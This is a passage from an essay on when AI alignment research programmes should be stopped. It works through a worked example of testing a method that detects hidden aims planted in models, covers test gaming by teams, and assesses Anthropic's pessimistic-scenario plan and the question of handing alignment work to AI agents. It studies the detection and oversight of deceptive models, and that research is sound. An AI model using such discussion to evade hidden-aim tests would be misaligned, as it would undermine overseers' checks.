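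Goals also shift more than they do in medicine. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but an alignment team changes its method when something fails, and AI developers change the systems the method has to work on. A 2024 milestone about reading a model's written reasoning could be pointless by 2027 if the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Teams need some freedom to replace a milestone like that, but they could also use that freedom to avoid ever failing one.

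The last difference is that success may come suddenly. Statisticians can treat a half-finished trial as having half of its information. In the model of unknown difficulty, years of failure look much the same whether the solution is close or doesn't exist. A milestone is informative only if a working approach would show some progress before it succeeded.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme is developing a method to detect a model's hidden aims from its internal activity. Each December, an outside group trains ten new models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to give it a hidden aim. The programme's team then says which models have one, and passes if it is right about at least eight of the ten.

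Pure guessing would pass about 5% of the time. The outside group might also leave accidental clues, so suppose a hopeless approach passes 10% of the time. A working approach would still make mistakes, so suppose it passes 60% of the time, roughly the pass rate of a method that judges 77% of models correctly. Before any test, the funder gives the approach a 30% chance of working.

Out of 100 such programmes, 30 work and 70 don't. In the first year, 12 of the working programmes and 63 of the others miss the milestone. Of the 75 that miss, 12 work, so after a miss the funder's belief that the programme works falls to 16%. The same calculation gives the later rows.

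| Straight misses from the start | Belief that the approach works | Working approaches a rule would end here | Hopeless approaches it would let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 19% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 27% |

Stopping after two misses wrongly ends 16% of working approaches and lets 19% of hopeless ones continue because they pass at least once by luck. Waiting for a third miss wrongly ends only 6% of working approaches but lets 27% of hopeless ones continue. Changing the number of misses allowed reduces one error but increases the other, so only a better test would reduce both.

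A funder deciding whether to stop a programme after two misses or three has to consider what else the money could fund. About 62 of the 100 programmes miss twice. Funding all of them for a third year would rescue about three working approaches, at a cost of about 21 programme-years each, and about six hopeless programmes would also survive by luck. If the funder instead spent those 62 programme-years on new approaches, each with a 30% chance of working, about 11 working ones would pass their first test.

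So if equally good new ideas were plentiful, one miss would be enough reason to switch, but in alignment they may be scarce. If the best untried approach has only a 5% chance of working and costs the same to test, the marginal-value condition implies that the funder should continue the current programme after two misses, when belief that it will work is 8%, and stop after three, when it is 4%.

The rule should count passes as well as misses. A rule that ended any programme after two misses in a row would stop 71% of working approaches within ten years, because each year brings another chance to fail by bad luck. Repeated interim checks can end trials of good drugs for the same reason. An approach that passes once and then misses twice still has a 34% chance of working, slightly better than when it started. A funder can avoid this mistake by updating the probability that the approach works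 every year and stopping when it falls below a fixed level.

A three-miss rule works badly when success comes suddenly. Suppose a working approach passes only 15% of its early tests because its breakthrough comes late. Three straight misses would lower the funder's belief that the approach works only from 30% to 27%, but the rule would end 61% of working approaches. A programme like that needs a different test or a fixed budget that the funder is willing to lose.

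### The parts of a usable rule

Here is how the example could look as a written rule.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Unit being stopped | This method of detecting hidden aims. The team and its wider goal continue |
| Observable | How many of ten models from an outside group the method judges correctly |
| Threshold and date | Fewer than eight correct in December 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
| Who judges | Three outside researchers with no stake in the method, who publish the result |
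| Where the resources go | A year of funding for the same team to start another approach |
| What would restart the work | A related method passes the test elsewhere, or someone removes the cause of the failures |

Naming the unit prevents the kind of misreading that followed the ALPAC report. People outside the team should be able to check the observable, as they can with a well-written Metaculus question.

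The plan for the resources affects whether anyone will obey the rule. People who expect to lose their jobs have a strong reason to argue that the test was unfair, and a year's funding for their next idea would make it easier for them to be honest. A funder could also reward a team for finding out quickly that an approach fails. According to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?*, Duke similarly recommends giving credit for progress even if a project doesn't reach its goal.

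A restart condition is useful partly because results from stopped work tend to understate how well a method works. Walter and colleagues note that trials stopped for futility underestimate the treatment's effect on average, because a run of bad luck is one reason people stop. The same should be true when someone drops an alignment method after three poor results. Keeping the code, data and notes usable would make the work much easier to resume.

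It would also be sensible for a team inside a company to include a clause that voids the year's test if the company doesn't provide the computing power or staff it promised. Otherwise, managers could withhold resources from a programme and then close it for missing its milestone.

### Gaming the measure

Any test that decides people's funding will change what they work on. In the example, the team could learn what kinds of hidden aims the outside group usually plants and tune its method to those. Suppose this lets a hopeless approach pass 40% of the time. A pass would then raise the funder's belief only to 39% instead of 72%, and 64% of hopeless approaches would survive a two-miss rule. This can happen without cheating, because a team that honestly tries to improve its score will also drift toward tuning its method to the test.

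Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they gave AI agents benchmarks to improve. They hid one benchmark from the agents and combined the others so that a method scored zero overall if there was even one on which it made no progress. An ordinary average would give 60% to a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. It couldn't change the paper later, so it couldn't invent a reason for whatever happened to work.

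Human teams could adopt all of these precautions fairly easily. The outside group could change the kinds of hidden aims every year, keep some of them secret and publish its own scoring plan. But even if these steps made the test impossible to game, they wouldn't show that the method can find aims that a model develops by itself, which may look quite different from planted ones.

### Evidence that arrives too late

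The median AI safety leader expected an even chance of AGI by 2033, so a programme that began now and failed three yearly tests would have used up almost half the time until then. Testing every six months would help only if six months of work could change the result. Otherwise, the second test would mostly repeat the first, and the funder would wrongly count one failure as two.

A stopping rule could name an event as well as a date, because the real deadline depends on how fast AI progresses. For example, the team could agree to hold a final review in December 2029 or as soon as AI systems can run a month-long research project without help, whichever comes first. If AI progressed faster than expected, the review would come early, while the team could still move to something else.

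Another remedy is staged funding, which makes stopping the default. Work ends after each stage unless someone shows that it deserves another, whereas a kill criterion lets it continue until someone proves that it has failed. Stopping by default works well for an approach with many alternatives, but poorly for slow theoretical work, which may have nothing to show for years even when it is going well.

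### Whether a rule should bind

The best argument against binding rules is that people learn things they didn't foresee. The test may turn out to be faulty, or a rival method may fail and make the one under review more valuable. A strict rule could also discourage researchers from pursuing ambitious ideas, since easier projects are more likely to pass every milestone. And a company that wanted to cut its spending on safety could use a missed milestone as an excuse.

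The best argument for setting stopping rules in advance is that a team can always find a reason to break a promise to stop, because it will know something that the people who wrote the rule didn't. Some of these reasons will be right, which makes the wrong ones more convincing.

Medicine often uses stopping rules that people can override, though not freely. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, quotes a trial with a non-binding futility boundary, which researchers can cross and continue the trial without invalidating the final statistics. Under the guideline, every protocol should also state who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision. The antibiotics trial also requires a written explanation for a refusal.

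Something like this seems best for alignment. The judges would publish their recommendation, and a funder who continued anyway would have to publish a reason and a new date. The rule could allow only one extension, so that the funder couldn't keep extending every year. In the worked example, the funder would stop after two misses unless they could defend a third year in public.

### Rules for projects, funders and the whole field

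A stopping rule is easiest to apply to a single project. A project has one approach, so researchers can design a test around it, and if they stop by mistake, the field loses one method but keeps its researchers.

A funder's rule has to account for other funders. If five groups support an approach, one can leave without much harm, but if all five use the same test and date, they will leave together, possibly without anyone noticing that the approach has disappeared. Funders could avoid this by announcing their plans early, so that one of them can decide to stay. They also need a rule for work that no longer needs their money, as with ARIA's cancelled grant.

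A stopping rule for the whole field is the hardest to justify. The chance of success below which a project stops can be fairly high, because its people and money can move to another approach to alignment. If the whole field stopped, they would have to move to something else entirely, such as preventing pandemics or trying to stop the development of superintelligence. A programme with a 4% chance of success might not be worth continuing if it could be replaced by one with a 30% chance, but it might be well worth funding if it were the best chance anyone had.

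It would also be hard to say what observation should trigger the rule. Suppose ten independent approaches each missed three milestones in the worked example. Each would have about a 4% chance of working, but the chance that at least one worked would still be about 31%. If they all relied on one false assumption, that chance would be much lower, but then the right response might be to try approaches that don't rely on it.

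Evidence that alignment is very hard can be a reason to spend more on it. Roger Dearnaley argues in *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) that clear evidence of a problem the size of the Apollo programme, which he estimates cost about $200 billion in today's money, would justify a dramatic increase in funding. He thinks that if there were clear evidence that alignment was impossible, the only rational course would be to enforce a pause on AI. Some researchers would still be needed then, to explain and check the evidence for the pause.

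The most serious problem with a stopping rule for the whole field is that a mistake would be hard to reverse. Other researchers can later notice that an abandoned project deserved another try, but if the whole field stopped, few people would be left to notice, and AI developers would probably continue their work. A field-wide rule would therefore need much stronger evidence than a rule for one project, and it is hard to see how researchers could get that evidence in time to use it.

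A few people have said what would make them leave the field. One alignment researcher, asked in an online discussion what would make further safety work a poor use of time, said a less than 30% chance of AGI within 50 years. The researcher would also stop if Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Dario Amodei all thought that alignment was solved. Unlike most published conditions, this second one specifies who decides whether it has been met. But it requires agreement between people who disagree about much of the subject, so it would rarely end work too early and might never end it.

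### Anthropic's pessimistic scenario

The best-known published condition is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides possible futures into three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, the methods of 2023 are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a big enough scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

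In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would collect as much evidence as possible that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were only close to impossible, the company might instead support halting AI progress while everyone concentrated on safety research.

Anthropic's plan meets some of the requirements listed above. It specifies where the effort would go and includes an observable of sorts, since the company would treat the failure of its safety methods as a key sign that the problem can't be solved. It also identifies the unit that would stop, which is the development of very advanced AI. Alignment research would continue if the problem were nearly impossible, and if it were impossible, much of that research would shift to gathering proof.

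The plan has no threshold, date or judge. It doesn't specify how many methods would have to fail, or how badly. Anthropic would decide by default, although it earns its money from the models it would have to stop building. The plan also doesn't specify what would allow development to resume after a halt.

These gaps come partly from the problem itself. Anthropic warns that the signs of a pessimistic scenario may be "sudden and hard to spot", and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. An Anthropic researcher who discussed the plan online said that the first goal for most pessimistic scenarios was simply to recognise them. The researcher also thought that staff, on average, gave roughly equal weight to the whole range of possibilities.

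Anthropic's plan is to assume that it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it has little effect unless Anthropic specifies what evidence would be sufficient. Meanwhile, the company has kept building more capable models. A critic in the same discussion complained that the plan could justify this in any of the three scenarios, because even in the worst one Anthropic would want advanced models to show how dangerous they were.

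A more usable version would name a test like the one in the worked example and an outside panel to judge it. For instance, Anthropic could commit that if no method passed by the end of 2028, it would publish the results and train no larger models until one did. The company might reasonably choose a different test or date, but naming them would let outsiders tell whether it had kept its word.

### Leaving because AI does the work better

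Researchers could also stop because they are no longer needed. S. Alex Bradt raised the question in a June 2025 forum post titled "Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical AI safety careers?", which LessWrong's *AI-Assisted Alignment* lists with no comments. A stopping rule should answer that question. A condition such as "when AI does the work better" is only a partial answer, because it leaves open which work, how to measure it, and who decides.

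A year earlier, *When do alignment researchers retire?* (Taylor, 2024) had divided the question by kind of work. People might supply information about human values, look for evidence that a system is misaligned, set the direction of research, or make up for technical weaknesses in the AI, and each of these roles could end at a different time. In a reply, Seth Herd predicted that human alignment work would be most intense and most important while AI was better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

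The strongest evidence that AI already does some of the work better than people comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents beat the ideas of 28 human researchers. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea for each fault. Five agents worked at a time, so this cost about $130 per fault, not counting the chips they used for training. Thirty runs that started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

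This nearly meets a stopping condition for the job of proposing training methods for faults that have good benchmarks. It falls short because only the agents could revise their ideas, and because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. Chen and colleagues read the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

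A fair rule would give people and AI agents the same time, money and chances to revise, then compare their final methods on a hidden test. If the agents won two years running, funders would stop paying people to do that job and move them to one where the agents hadn't yet won. If a method from the agents later failed in a way the test had missed, people would return to that job. Africa, a researcher, already argues that funders shouldn't hire mainly for work that AI can do, and should look for people who can build tools for AI researchers and organise large numbers of them.

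The rule is hard to apply to checking whether a powerful system is hiding its aims. To show that AI does this better than people, someone would need to know the right answers, and if people could get those reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem. An AI system put forward as the better judge would also be judging systems like itself. This should therefore be the last work people give up, even if AI seems better at it.
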